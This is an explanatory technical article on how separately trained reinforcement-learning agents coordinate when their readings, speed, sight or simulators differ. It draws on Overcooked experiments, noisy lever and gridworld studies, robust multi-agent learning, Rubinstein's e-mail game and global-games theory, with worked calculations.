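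$$R(s_t, a_t) = \text{sparse}(s_t, a_t) + \sum_{k} w_k f_k$$

The sparse reward is for deliveries, $f_k$ is an event or condition such as picking up a dish or standing close to a pot, and $w_k$ is its weight. Two designers who want the same thing can still choose different weights. Powell and colleagues used six such features, each with a weight between 0 and 10, and trained each test partner on one random set of weights.

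Their own agent was a committee of ten best responses that voted on every action in the test. To train it, they chose ten sets of weights and, for each set, trained a varied population of agents and a best response to that population. For comparison, they also tested a single best response and a committee whose ten members had all trained with the same standard weights. The scores are average sparse rewards with unfamiliar partners.

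| Kitchen | Single agent | Committee, same weights | Committee, random weights | Committee, evenly spread weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 85.6 | 131.4 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 49.3 | 58.7 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 54.2 | 69.7 |

The committee with the same weights did much better than the single agent, so part of the improvement comes from voting. Different weights raised the score further in every kitchen, and by more when the researchers spread the weights evenly over the possible range.

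But variety is probably not the whole explanation. Another committee used weights that a small neural network had predicted would lead to high scores. Its weights were the least varied, yet it came first in two of the three kitchens and second in the other. Some sets of weights may produce better cooks, which would help with any partner. Powell and colleagues' results suggest that a designer can prepare an agent for partners trained on other rewards. However, the study had no control group of partners trained on the standard weights, so it does not show how much the other rewards had lowered the scores to begin with.

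## Partners that differ in noise, speed or sight

In a game with only one move, an agent that knows the levers' payoffs exactly cannot help a partner with poor readings, because each has to choose before seeing what the other does. Anwar and colleagues also tested three games with many steps. In one, the agents choose from the same levers 16 times. The other two are gridworlds in which partners differ in how fast they act or how far they see. Over several steps, an agent can learn something about its partner and adjust, but whether it does depends on the partners it met in training.

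### Sixteen rounds at the levers

The agents receive their noisy readings once, at the start. From the second round on, each also sees which lever the other pulled in the previous round.

In the earlier example, A's fairly accurate readings led it to lever 2, which is worth 6.0, and B's poor readings led it to lever 3, which is worth 3.9. Both therefore lose 2 points in the first round. Their total after that depends on which one switches to the other's lever.

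| From round 2 on | Total over 16 rounds |
|---|---|
| A stays, B copies A | 15 × 6.0 − 2 = 88 |
| B stays, A copies B | 15 × 3.9 − 2 = 56.5 |
| Both stay | −32 |
| Each copies the other's last lever | −32 |

(In the last case they swap levers every round and never meet.)

The agents therefore need a rule for who leads. A sensible rule is for the agent with less noise to stay where it is and the other to copy it. B then benefits from A's readings without seeing them. This rule is less arbitrary than keeping left, because the opposite rule earns less on average. But it doesn't apply when both agents have the same noise, so they have to break the tie in some other way, much as in Treutlein and colleagues' game with two levers and two rounds.

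By a rough calculation, a pair with a noisy follower scores higher when its leader has accurate readings. Two agents with perfect readings earn 6.69 points per round on average, or 107 over the game. If one agent has perfect readings and the other, with a noise of 5, guesses in the first round and then follows, they earn about 101. If the leader also has a noise of 5, they earn about 85.

Anwar and colleagues compared three kinds of training in this game. In self-play and in Noisy Other-Play, which shuffles the labels of the levers, both agents' noise levels stayed fixed throughout training. In the third kind, meta-NZSC, the program also shuffled the labels but drew each agent's noise level at random between 0 and 5, and the agents could see both levels. (Formally, this is still noisy zero-shot coordination, with a noise model that has two stages.)

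As in the one-move game, self-play agents did poorly with most unfamiliar partners, and Noisy Other-Play agents did well with partners that had the same noise level. But when the noise levels differed, Noisy Other-Play agents did only as well as if both had the higher level, so the less noisy agent's better readings brought no benefit. Some pairs, such as an agent with a noise level of 5 and one with a noise level of 0, could still fail to match in the last round.

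With meta-NZSC, a pair with noise levels of 0 and 5 did about as well as two agents with no noise. That fits the rough calculation, in which following a perfect leader loses only 6 of 107 points. Nearly all pairs matched by the final round.

The fixed noise levels in training explain why these agents failed. Two agents with perfect readings can match in every round by pulling the best lever, so once they have learned this, they get no more practice in responding to a mismatch. An agent whose partners always have a noise of 5 never meets one whose better readings make it worth following. Since both methods shuffled the labels, the improvement with meta-NZSC is good evidence that varying the noise levels in training helped.

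### Breeding a varied pool

For the gridworlds, Anwar and colleagues replaced Other-Play with maximum-entropy population training (MEP), which does not need a list of symmetries. Zhao, Song and colleagues developed MEP for agents that have to work with people (*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, 2021).

MEP first trains a pool of $n$ agents, each with a copy of itself as its partner. Besides the reward of the task, an agent earns a bonus for actions that are rare in the pool:

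$$r'_t = r_t - \alpha \log \bar{\pi}(a_t \mid s_t) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \bar{\pi} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi^{(i)}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of all the policies in the pool, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose four of five cooks always use the left pot and the fifth always uses the right one. The bonus is $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$ for the left pot and $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$ for the right pot, each multiplied by $\alpha$. If both pots are equally convenient, the bonus gives the four cooks who use the left pot a reason to try the right one.

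Zhao and colleagues started from a more direct measure of variety, the average entropy of the policies plus the average difference between pairs of them. This measure can become infinite, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the pool's size. The entropy of the average policy is never larger than the original measure and takes less computation. But it is the same for two cooks who each toss a coin to choose a pot as for a pair in which one always uses the left pot and the other always uses the right, although only the second pair has two different conventions.

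The next stage trains the final agent with partners from the pool, and chooses difficult partners more often. The method ranks the partners from 1 (the one the agent scores best with) to $n$ (the one it scores worst with), and chooses partner $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\text{rank}_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j \text{rank}_j^{\,\beta}}$$

With eight partners and $\beta = 3$, the hardest partner appears in 40% of training episodes and the easiest in less than 0.1%. Without this weighting, the agent could raise its average score by improving with easy partners and neglecting the others.

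In Overcooked, MEP agents scored higher than agents from five other methods in all five kitchens when their partner was a program that imitated human players. With real people, they had the highest average score, about the same as two people playing together. In one ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents had learned to carry soup in only one direction, while the MEP agent went in either direction, depending on where the person stood.

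Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that training with more diverse partners often fails to prepare agents reliably for new ones. Their method blocks some of the task's states to create a family of virtual environments, which exposes the agent to many kinds of suboptimal partners. They report better results than earlier methods, including with people. Their results suggest that small differences between environments, which cause trouble when designers do not know about them, can also add useful variety to training.

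Anwar and colleagues changed MEP mainly by training the final agent without noise at first, then gradually raising the noise to its full level. Without this gradual increase, the agents did not learn to coordinate well. The pool consisted of eight self-play agents with different seeds, and the bonus weight $\alpha$ was 0.01. In four of Zhao and colleagues' five kitchens, a bonus of that size raised the pool's entropy only slightly, and in the fifth it lowered it. The gridworld pool may therefore have got most of its variety from the seeds, though the effect of the bonus also depends on the game.

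### A slow partner and a distant key

In the first gridworld, two agents start in one corner of an 8 by 8 grid and look for mines. Each sees only the 3 by 3 area around it. A mine gives a reward only if both agents stand on it. One mine is always in the same place and gives 1 point. The other three move to random squares in every episode, and their rewards average 10, 10 and 20. Agents see a mine's reward only when they are close to it, and with some noise. A key in the corner farthest from the start triples all later rewards if both agents stand on it at the same time.

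An episode lasts 32 steps. A fast agent acts at every step, a medium one at every second step and a slow one at every fourth, so they get 32, 16 and 8 actions. Each knows its own speed but not its partner's. If agents cannot move diagonally, the key is 14 moves from the start. A slow agent cannot reach it, and a medium agent reaches it with two actions left. A fast agent has 18 left, enough to look for a mine that is now worth about 30 or 60 points.

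Going for the key is therefore the choice most likely to go wrong. A fast agent that wrongly assumes its partner is fast will walk to the key and wait for a partner that cannot arrive, while the slow partner may be waiting at the 1-point mine. If the fast agent wrongly assumes its partner is slow, both may settle for the 1-point mine when they had time for the key and a much better mine.

The agents could avoid this mistake by watching each other's first moves, which they can do because they start on the same square. About four steps should usually be enough to tell how fast the partner is. But that is an eighth of the episode, and an agent that has trained only with partners of its own speed has no reason to use it this way.

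### Secret tokens across a barrier

The second gridworld tests what happens when an agent misjudges how far its partner can see. A barrier divides a 3 by 12 grid into two halves with six columns each, and each agent stays in its own half. The halves mirror each other, so every square has a counterpart with the same payoff. Average payoffs rise from 4 points in the column next to the barrier to 24 in the column farthest from it. (The paper also says that they rise by 2 per column, but going from 4 to 24 takes steps of 4.)

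At every step, each agent receives a new secret token with one of nine values. It then moves or stays, and guesses the other agent's token. If the agents stand on matching squares and both guess correctly, they earn the payoff of their square. Otherwise they lose 1 point.

An agent can read its partner's token only if the partner is within view. It always faces the barrier and sees between 2 and 12 columns. It observes its own range exactly but gets a noisy reading of its partner's, which is correct half the time, off by one column 30% of the time and off by two 20% of the time.

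The agents have to decide how far from the barrier to stand. Suppose A sees 8 columns and B sees 4. Both can read the tokens from column 2, where they earn 8 points per step on average. If A estimates B's range at 6 columns, it will move out to column 3, where they can earn 12 points. If B stays in column 2, their squares no longer match and they lose a point per step. If B follows A, it can no longer see A's token and has to guess, with a one-in-nine chance of being right. They then average (12 − 8)/9 = 0.44 points per step, even if A always guesses correctly. If A instead estimates B's range at 2 columns, it will stay in column 1, where they earn 4 points per step. In this example, overestimating B's range loses the agents about twice as many points as underestimating it.

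A can see that B has stopped in column 2 and can go back, so the agent with longer sight should follow the one with shorter sight. In the lever game, the better-informed agent should lead. An agent therefore cannot carry a rule such as "the more capable partner leads" from one game to the other.

### Training with unequal partners

In the gridworlds, the three kinds of training differed as follows:

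| Training | Partner's speed or sight | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Same as the agent's own | The agent's own training partner |
| NZSC | Same as the agent's own | Eight self-play agents |
| Meta-NZSC | Varies | The same eight and the successful NZSC agents, 9 to 18 in all |

The results resembled those for the repeated levers. Self-play agents coordinated well with themselves but generally poorly with others. NZSC agents coordinated well with unfamiliar partners whose speed or sight matched their own, and less well when it differed. Meta-NZSC agents coordinated best with partners of different ability, though in the mining game they did not always coordinate by the final step.

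The comparison between NZSC and meta-NZSC is less controlled here than in the lever game, because the meta-NZSC agents also trained with a larger pool that included more skilled partners. They might have improved somewhat even if all of those partners had been equally fast.

In the mining game, two slow meta-NZSC agents scored higher together than two slow agents trained with NZSC or self-play. Anwar and colleagues explain that the slow meta-NZSC agents had trained with faster partners, which made them explore more and learn that the randomly placed mines are worth more. They took such a mine if they happened to see one and otherwise went to the 1-point mine. The other slow agents had apparently never learned this, so their low scores were at least partly due to a lack of skill and had little to do with misjudging a partner. Training with varied partners also helped to correct this lack of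 skill.

### Wrong assumptions and larger teams

Anwar and colleagues ran most of their further checks on the repeated lever game, which needs only 20 million training steps, compared with 300 million for the mines and 500 million for the tokens.

Meta-NZSC agents normally see their partner's exact noise level. In one check, they saw it with a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 2, and still coordinated well. A rigid rule that the agent with less noise leads would often fail when the error is large and the noise levels are close. If the noise levels are 2 and 3 and the error has a standard deviation of 2, each agent has a 31% chance of getting the order wrong. In about 43% of games, exactly one of them would be wrong, so both would lead or both would follow. With noise levels of 0 and 5, each agent's chance of getting the order wrong falls below 1%. The agents had presumably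 learned something more flexible, such as giving way after several mismatches.

Another check tested what happens if designers do not know how payoffs are distributed. Agents trained on a uniform distribution matched about as often as agents trained on the correct one. But the levers are an easy case, for the same reason as in the one-move game, and Anwar and colleagues warn that the result may depend on how similar the two distributions are. The check also did not measure how much the agents earned.

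All agents had to pull the same lever, and performance fell as the team grew, usually more with noise than without. The researchers could not train teams of more than five. Performance fell even without noise, which suggests a problem with learning, because agents with perfect readings can all pull the best lever, however many there are. At the start of training, when agents act at random, two agents match one time in three, but five match only one time in 81. The larger team therefore gets far fewer chances to learn from success.

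### When only one agent has trained for differences

A meta-NZSC agent paired with an NZSC agent did not do markedly better than two NZSC agents. There were small improvements in some cases, for example when a slow and a medium agent looked for mines together.

The levers may explain this. Suppose the meta-NZSC agent has perfect readings and its partner has a noise of 5. The meta-NZSC agent can stay on the best lever, but a partner that never learned to follow will not join it. If the partner stays on one lever, the agent can join it there, but that lever was chosen from poor readings and yields about 5.6 points per round instead of 6.7. So an agent can avoid repeated mismatches on its own but cannot make its partner use the better information.

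The opposite case, where the NZSC agent has the perfect readings, should be easier because the meta-NZSC agent only has to copy it. Copying works if the NZSC agent stays on its lever after a mismatch, but the NZSC agent may never have had to learn to do that. At the levers, the meta-NZSC agent had trained only with partners that were learning the same method, so it had no experience with NZSC agents. In the gridworlds its pool did include NZSC agents, and the benefit was still small.

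A designer who cannot control the partner's training therefore cannot expect the full benefit that two meta-NZSC agents achieve together. This problem is closer to ad hoc teamwork than to zero-shot coordination, so it makes sense to train the agent with the partners it is likely to meet, including narrowly trained ones that do not adapt. Persuading other designers to vary their partners' abilities too, if possible, may help more than further improving one's own agent.

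One-sided training can work. It did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with people and in Powell and colleagues' study of different reward weights, although the partners in both had no special training. Both studies used Overcooked, where an agent can often make up for its partner by doing more of the work itself, as the MEP agent did when it delivered soup while its human partner was busy. In the tasks with levers, mines or tokens, however, an agent earns nothing unless its partner does the right thing at the same moment.

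### A team that shares a wrong simulator

A separate line of research, robust multi-agent reinforcement learning, also deals with simulators that differ from the real task. Instead of averaging over possible tasks, it usually prepares for the worst one:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ J(\pi, P)$$

Here $P$ is a model of how the environment responds to actions, and the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains all models within a certain distance of the simulator.

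Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, show why this can matter with a mixed-motive game between a fisherman and a law enforcement agency. The game is played in two cities that differ only in one parameter, which is 0.049 in city A and 0.051 in city B. The fisherman loses his licence under the equilibrium from city A but goes unpunished under the one from city B. The robust version of the game, in which each player guards against its own uncertainty set, has the same solution in both cities. This makes two designers with slightly different simulators less likely to arrive at incompatible policies, at least if the game has only one robust solution.

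But in a cooperative task, agents that each guard against their own worst case can end up working against each other. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two agents, two actions each and two possible models of the environment. The table gives the team's return, up to a constant factor.

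| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The team can guarantee a return of 0.7 if both agents choose the same action. But suppose each agent considers only its own share of the return. For action 1, agent 1's share is 0 in model 1 and 0.2 in model 2. For action 2, it is 0.3 in model 1 and 0.1 in model 2. The worst cases are 0 and 0.1, so agent 1 chooses action 2. By the same reasoning, agent 2 chooses action 1, and the team is guaranteed only 0.6. This happens because each agent's worst-case model depends on which action it is evaluating. Qu and colleagues therefore train the whole team together against one shared worst case.

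They tested the method on heating and cooling in simulated buildings. When both the climate and the season differed from training, the better of their two versions scored 9% to 43% higher than ordinary training, depending on the underlying algorithm, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. In the combat game StarCraft II, moderate caution raised the win rate when the agents' observations became noisy, but too much caution lowered it.

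The tests changed the environment but kept each team together, so they do not settle the case of separately trained partners. Members of a team trained in a wrong simulator all make the same mistake, and the lever calculation showed that shared errors do little harm to coordination. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) similarly complain in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the field often takes robustness to mean resilience to noise and leaves out changes in how agents interact. Qu and colleagues leave decentralised training and separate uncertainty sets for each agent to future work.

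In their own example, "both choose 1" and "both choose 2" are equally safe, and a team that trains together will settle on one of them. Two teams that train separately may settle on different ones. If they do and then swap members, the new pairs play "1, 2" or "2, 1" and can be sure of only 0.4 or 0.6.

Designers may also choose different levels of caution. One of Qu and colleagues' two versions assumes that at each step, with probability $\rho$, the worst possible thing happens. In training, this has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\rho)$. The robot in the earlier example should wait for 10 points when $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\rho = 0.1$, its discount factor falls to 0.891, so the 10 points are worth only 1.0 now, and it should take the 5 points that come sooner, which are worth 2.8. Two firms with identical simulators could build robots that pursue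 different rewards only because one firm was more cautious.

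## The e-mail game and global games: when almost shared knowledge is not enough

Anwar and colleagues let agents see different versions of a task, but assume that everybody knows how large the differences tend to be. Since the late 1980s, game theorists have studied what happens when a game is almost common knowledge. In two of their models, a tiny gap in shared knowledge stops cooperation altogether, however well informed each agent is. In both models, though, each agent has its own payoff, and much of the damage disappears when the agents share one reward, as in a Dec-POMDP.

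### Messages about messages

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, describes two agents who each choose a safe or a risky action. The game is in one of two states, which can be called ordinary and risky, and the ordinary state is the more likely one. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2018), in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, write the payoffs with a gain $M$ and a larger loss $L$. With $M = 1$ and $L = 2$, they are as follows, agent 1's payoff first:

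| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Ordinary state | Risky state |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Risky, safe | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| Safe, risky | 0, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Both risky | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agents learn about the state in this way:

1. Agent 1 sees the state. Agent 2 does not.
2. In the ordinary state, nothing more happens. In the risky state, agent 1's computer sends agent 2's computer a message.
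3. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Every message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends at the first loss.
4. Each agent sees how many messages its own computer has sent, and then chooses an action.

In the risky state, the agents' computers send ten messages on average. If agent 1's computer has sent five of them, agent 1 knows that the state is risky, knows that agent 2 knows it, knows that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows it, and so on for several more levels. If the state were common knowledge, both agents could take the risky action and earn 1. Rubinstein proved that they never do so in any equilibrium where agent 1 plays safe in the ordinary state.

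The proof starts with the case where agent 2 has received no message. Either the state is ordinary, or it is risky and the first message got lost. Even if both states were equally likely at the start, the probability of the ordinary state is now 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91. Agent 1 plays safe in the ordinary state, so agent 2's expected payoff from the risky action is at most 0.91 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1 = −1.73, and agent 2 plays safe too.

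Next comes an agent 1 whose computer has sent one message and received no answer. The message may have got lost, with probability 0.1, or it may have arrived and the reply got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability that agent 2 never received it is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.09} = 0.526$$

In that case agent 2 plays safe, as the previous step showed. Even if agent 2 takes the risky action in the other case, agent 1's expected payoff from the risky action is at most 0.526 × (−2) + 0.474 × 1 = −0.58. The safe action gives 0, so agent 1 plays safe.

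Agent 2 is in the same position when its first confirmation goes unanswered. Its partner plays safe if the confirmation got lost, which again has probability 0.526, so the risky action is again worth at most −0.58. The same argument then applies to every number of messages. Earlier messages don't help, because the calculation depends only on the last one.

More reliable computers don't restore cooperation either, unless no message is ever lost. Even if only one message in a million gets lost, the probability that the last one failed to arrive is slightly above one half, and the risky action is worth taking only if that probability is at most one third.

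(As Grafenhofer and Kuhle point out, always taking the risky action, even in the ordinary state, is also an equilibrium. It disappears if two risky actions cost the agents anything at all in the ordinary state.)

### Other ways to pass on the news

According to *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds when the messages have more realistic timing, and when there are more than two agents who meet publicly but never all at once.

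A symmetrical arrangement can avoid this failure, however. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) introduces a mediator that informs both agents in the same way. Suppose the mediator sends each agent one message, and each message gets lost independently with probability 0.1. An agent that receives its message knows there is a 90% chance that its partner received one too. If the partner acts on its message, the risky action has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so acting on the message is an equilibrium. With these payoffs, it remains an equilibrium as long as no more than a third of messages get lost. Agents do better here by exchanging less information, because there are no confirmations to get lost.

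Grafenhofer and Kuhle instead give each agent a second signal, a slightly unreliable reading of how many messages its partner has received. If this signal is precise enough, the agents can again take the risky action in equilibrium, but there are many such equilibria. The agents can start to act after any number of messages. They can also rely on the signals unequally, with one agent using mostly its own count and the other using mostly its reading of that count. The unequal equilibria give the agents higher payoffs than the equal ones, but either agent can take either role. The extra information therefore solves Rubinstein's problem but leaves the agents with a choice between conventions, a problem that separately trained agents already have.

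### Who pays for a mismatch

In Rubinstein's game, when one agent takes the risky action alone, it bears the whole loss of 2, and the partner that played safe loses nothing. When a team is trained by reinforcement learning on a shared reward, the loss counts against both agents, and this difference matters a great deal. The variant below is an addition to Rubinstein's analysis.

Suppose that a mismatch costs both agents 2 points, and leave the other payoffs as they are. Agent 1 takes the risky action whenever the state is risky. Agent 2 takes it if it has received at least one message. In the risky state, the first message arrives 90% of the time, so the return is

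$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.7$$

Neither agent can gain by changing its own action:

- Agent 1, without an answer, gives a probability of 0.526 to agent 2 having received nothing. The risky action is worth −0.58, as before. But the safe action is now worth 0.526 × 0 + 0.474 × (−2) = −0.95, which is worse.
- Agent 1, with an answer, knows that agent 2 will take the risky action. Joining in earns 1, and playing safe costs 2.
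- Agent 2, with a message, knows that the state is risky and that agent 1 will act. It also earns 1 by joining in.
- Agent 2, without a message, gives the ordinary state a probability of at least 0.91. Agent 1 plays safe there, so agent 2 should too.

When messages are lost at rate $\varepsilon$, the return in the risky state is $1 - 3\varepsilon$, or 0.97 at a loss rate of 1%. The return approaches 1 as the loss rate falls to zero.

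When agents share a reward, any change by one agent that raises its own return also raises the team's. A joint policy with the highest possible return is therefore always an equilibrium, and no chain of reasoning can rule it out. This holds for trained networks as well as for perfectly logical players, because it depends only on the returns.

Training may not find this policy. Always playing safe is still an equilibrium, because both agents now lose 2 points if only one takes the risky action. Separate training runs may also settle on different rules. Suppose agent 1 acts at once, while an agent 2 from another run waits until it has received two messages. The second message reaches it only if three messages in a row arrive, which happens 73% of the time. The pair then averages 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 2 = 0.19 in the risky state, far below 0.7. Incompatible conventions are therefore still a problem,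 and waiting for messages adds to the losses.

### How much shared belief is enough

In 1989, Monderer and Samet introduced a measure of this kind of near-agreement called common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if every agent gives it a probability of at least $p$, every agent gives a probability of at least $p$ to all of them doing so, and so on without end. With $p = 1$, this is essentially common knowledge. They also showed that the endless list reduces to a single condition. Some event must occur such that, whenever it does, every agent gives a probability of at least $p$ to that event and at least $p$ to the original one.

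In the e-mail game, the state "risky" is never common p-belief for any $p$ above 0.474, however many messages the agents exchange. Any event that could support a stronger belief includes a case with the fewest messages. In that case, one of the agents cannot rule out that there was one message fewer, which would fall outside the event, and gives the event a probability of at most 0.474.

An agent in Rubinstein's game should take the risky action only if its partner will do so with probability at least 2/3, so 0.474 is too low. If each agent instead loses 2 from a mismatch, the required probability falls to 0.4, and 0.474 is enough even though the agents have the same information as before.

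Monderer and Samet studied games with finitely many agents and actions. They showed that if, with probability close to 1, the payoffs are common p-belief with $p$ also close to 1, then each equilibrium of the game with commonly known payoffs has a close counterpart. In this counterpart, the agents behave almost the same, and none could gain more than a small amount by changing its own behavior. The result shows which policies are nearly stable, but it does not guarantee that agents from separate runs will choose the same one.

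Kajii and Morris asked in 1997 which equilibria survive every kind of small uncertainty. They count uncertainty as small if, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, every agent knows that its own payoffs are exactly those of the original game. In the remaining cases, the payoffs and beliefs can be anything, as long as the agents share the same prior probabilities. An equilibrium is robust to incomplete information if, for small enough $\varepsilon$, every such game has an equilibrium with almost the same behaviour.

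The e-mail game shows how an equilibrium can fail this test. Suppose the risky state occurs 99% of the time, only 1% of messages get lost, and the agents incur a small penalty if both take the risky action in the ordinary state. Then 98% of the time, both agents know that the state is risky. The induction still applies, so they always play safe. Taking the risky action together is therefore not robust.

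Kajii and Morris give one sufficient condition for an equilibrium to be robust, based on p-dominance (also defined in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides). Each agent has a threshold, the lowest probability of the others playing their part of the equilibrium at which its own part is surely the best reply. The equilibrium is robust if these thresholds add up to less than 1. In the risky state of Rubinstein's game, they add up to 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33 for the risky action and 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67 for the safe one, so the safe action is robust. With a shared loss, the thresholds for the risky action add up to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it becomes the robust one.

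Takashi Ui extended this to larger games in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* (2001). In a potential game, there is a single function of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Ui proved that if exactly one combination of actions maximises this function, that combination is a robust equilibrium. His test of robustness is slightly narrower than Kajii and Morris's. It considers only cases where every agent either has its original payoffs or has one action that is best whatever the others do.

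Every common-interest game is a potential game because the shared reward is a potential function, so a combination of actions that is strictly better for the team than all others is robust in Ui's sense. This is reassuring for teams with a shared reward, but it does not cover the cases that have caused most of the trouble in cross-play. When two cars can both keep left or both keep right, there is no single best combination, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem also requires payoffs to be exactly right most of the time, whereas Anwar and colleagues' agents slightly misread every lever in every game.

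Carlsson and Ganslandt (1998) report a related link between noise and potential in *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*. They added noise to symmetric coordination games and obtained unique solutions, which agreed with earlier experiments on people.

### A noisy look at the payoffs

In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a whole family of games, and each agent gets a slightly noisy reading of them. This is close to the way Anwar and colleagues set up the levers. In the standard example, which Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, take from Carlsson and van Damme, two agents decide whether to invest:

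| | Other agent invests | Other agent stays out |
|---|---|---|
| This agent invests | $\theta$ | $\theta - 1$ |
| This agent stays out | 0 | 0 |

If both players know $\theta$, each does best to invest when $\theta$ is above 1 and to stay out when it is below 0, whatever the other does. Between 0 and 1 there are two equilibria, one where both invest and one where both stay out. For example, at $\theta = 0.4$, two investors earn 0.4 each, while a lone investor loses 0.6.

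Now each agent sees only a reading $x$, which is $\theta$ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Morris and Shin assume that all values of $\theta$ are equally likely beforehand, so for an agent that reads $x$, the expected value of $\theta$ is $x$, and its partner's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own.

Suppose the partner invests only when its reading is above some cutoff $k$. An agent that reads $x$ expects to earn

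$$x - \Phi\left(\frac{k - x}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

by investing, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the whole second term is the probability that the partner stays out. If both agents use the same cutoff, an agent whose reading is exactly $k$ gives its partner an even chance of investing. It therefore expects $k - 1/2$. At the cutoff it must be indifferent between investing and staying out, so $k = 1/2$.

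This is also the only strategy left after repeatedly removing actions that cannot be best. An agent with a reading above 1 invests regardless of what its partner does. Each agent can therefore expect its partner to invest at least on readings above 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, setting the expression above to zero at $k = 1$ shows that an agent should then invest on any reading above 0.85. Repeating this step lowers the threshold to 0.75, then to 0.69, 0.64 and 0.60, and in the end to 0.5. The same process, starting from readings below 0, rules out investing on readings up to 0.5.

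As the noise shrinks, two agents at $\theta = 0.4$ almost certainly both stay out, so each earns 0 instead of the 0.4 they would get if both invested. At $\sigma = 0.1$, each still invests by mistake with probability 0.16 and earns −0.07 on average. (Morris and Shin's printed formula for this probability has its sign reversed.) Less noise makes these mistakes rarer but does not remove the loss of 0.4, whereas the loss in the two-lever calculation shrinks toward zero with the noise.

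van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved a general version for two agents with two actions each. As the noise vanishes, repeated elimination leads the agents to the risk-dominant equilibrium, a concept from Harsanyi and Selten. To find it, take each equilibrium and multiply the two losses that the agents would suffer by leaving it one at a time. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game this is simply the best reply to a partner that chooses by tossing a coin. At $\theta = 0.4$, investing against a coin-tosser earns 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so staying out is risk-dominant.

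When the noise is very small, the prior need not be uniform. *Global Games* (Oyama, 2024) describes a general setting in which $\theta$ has a continuous density on a connected range, and the errors are bounded, have a continuous density and do not depend on $\theta$. There must also be extreme values of $\theta$ at which one action is best whatever the other agents do, and investing must become more attractive as $\theta$ rises and as more agents invest. Under similar assumptions, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to any number of agents and actions. One strategy profile still survives as the noise vanishes, but which one can now depend on the fine details of the noise.

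### The same game with a shared reward

The loss at $\theta = 0.4$ has the same source as the failure in the e-mail game. An agent that stays out ignores how much this lowers the payoff of a partner that invests. Suppose instead that each agent receives the average of the two payoffs. Both then get $\theta$ if both invest, $(\theta - 1)/2$ if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Against a partner that invests with probability 1/2, investing now yields $\theta/2$ more on average than staying out, so the cutoff moves from 1/2 to 0. At $\theta = 0.4$ with little noise, both agents invest and each earns 0.4.

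When two agents with two actions each share a reward, the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant. If one agent deviates from either equilibrium, the result is one of the same two mismatches. An agent that deviates from the better equilibrium loses more because it starts from a higher payoff. In such games, slightly noisy readings would help a team, because they would lead it to the better equilibrium and remove the need for a convention.

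People may not respond to noise as the theory predicts, though. Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues (2015), in *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing*, cite an experiment in which human players behaved only slightly differently under common and private information. There is also little reason to expect the effect in agents that each trained in one slightly wrong simulator, because if $\theta$ is always 0.4 there, neither action is ever clearly best for an agent's partner.

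Morris and Shin point out that, with two actions and very many agents, an agent can find the strategy that survives repeated elimination without long chains of reasoning about what others think. It only has to treat every possible share of investors as equally likely and choose the best action on that basis. A trained network could follow this rule without representing anyone's beliefs. High entropy bonuses, which keep partners half random during training, push learners toward a similar rule.

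### Learning from tasks that are merely similar

Steiner and Stewart (2008), in *Contagion through learning*, obtained a similar threshold without any private information or any reasoning about partners. Their agents see $\theta$ exactly and play the investment game again and again, but with a new $\theta$ each time. Since the same value practically never comes up twice, they have to learn from similar cases:

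1. Chance draws $\theta$, and both agents see it.
2. Each agent estimates what an action will pay by averaging what it paid in past rounds. Rounds with a similar $\theta$ count for more, according to a similarity function.
3. Each agent takes the action with the higher estimate.
4. Each agent sees what both of its actions would have paid, and adds this to its record.

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to all past rounds in which $\theta$ was within 0.1 of its present value. (Steiner and Stewart's example uses weights that fall off gradually, but equal weights make the arithmetic easier.) When $\theta$ is above 1, investing is always best, so both agents soon learn to invest there. In the worst case, the partner never invests below 1. At $\theta = 0.95$, the relevant past rounds run from 0.85 to 1.05, and three quarters of them lie below 1. The average payoff from investing in those rounds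 was 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, so the agent invests at 0.95 too.

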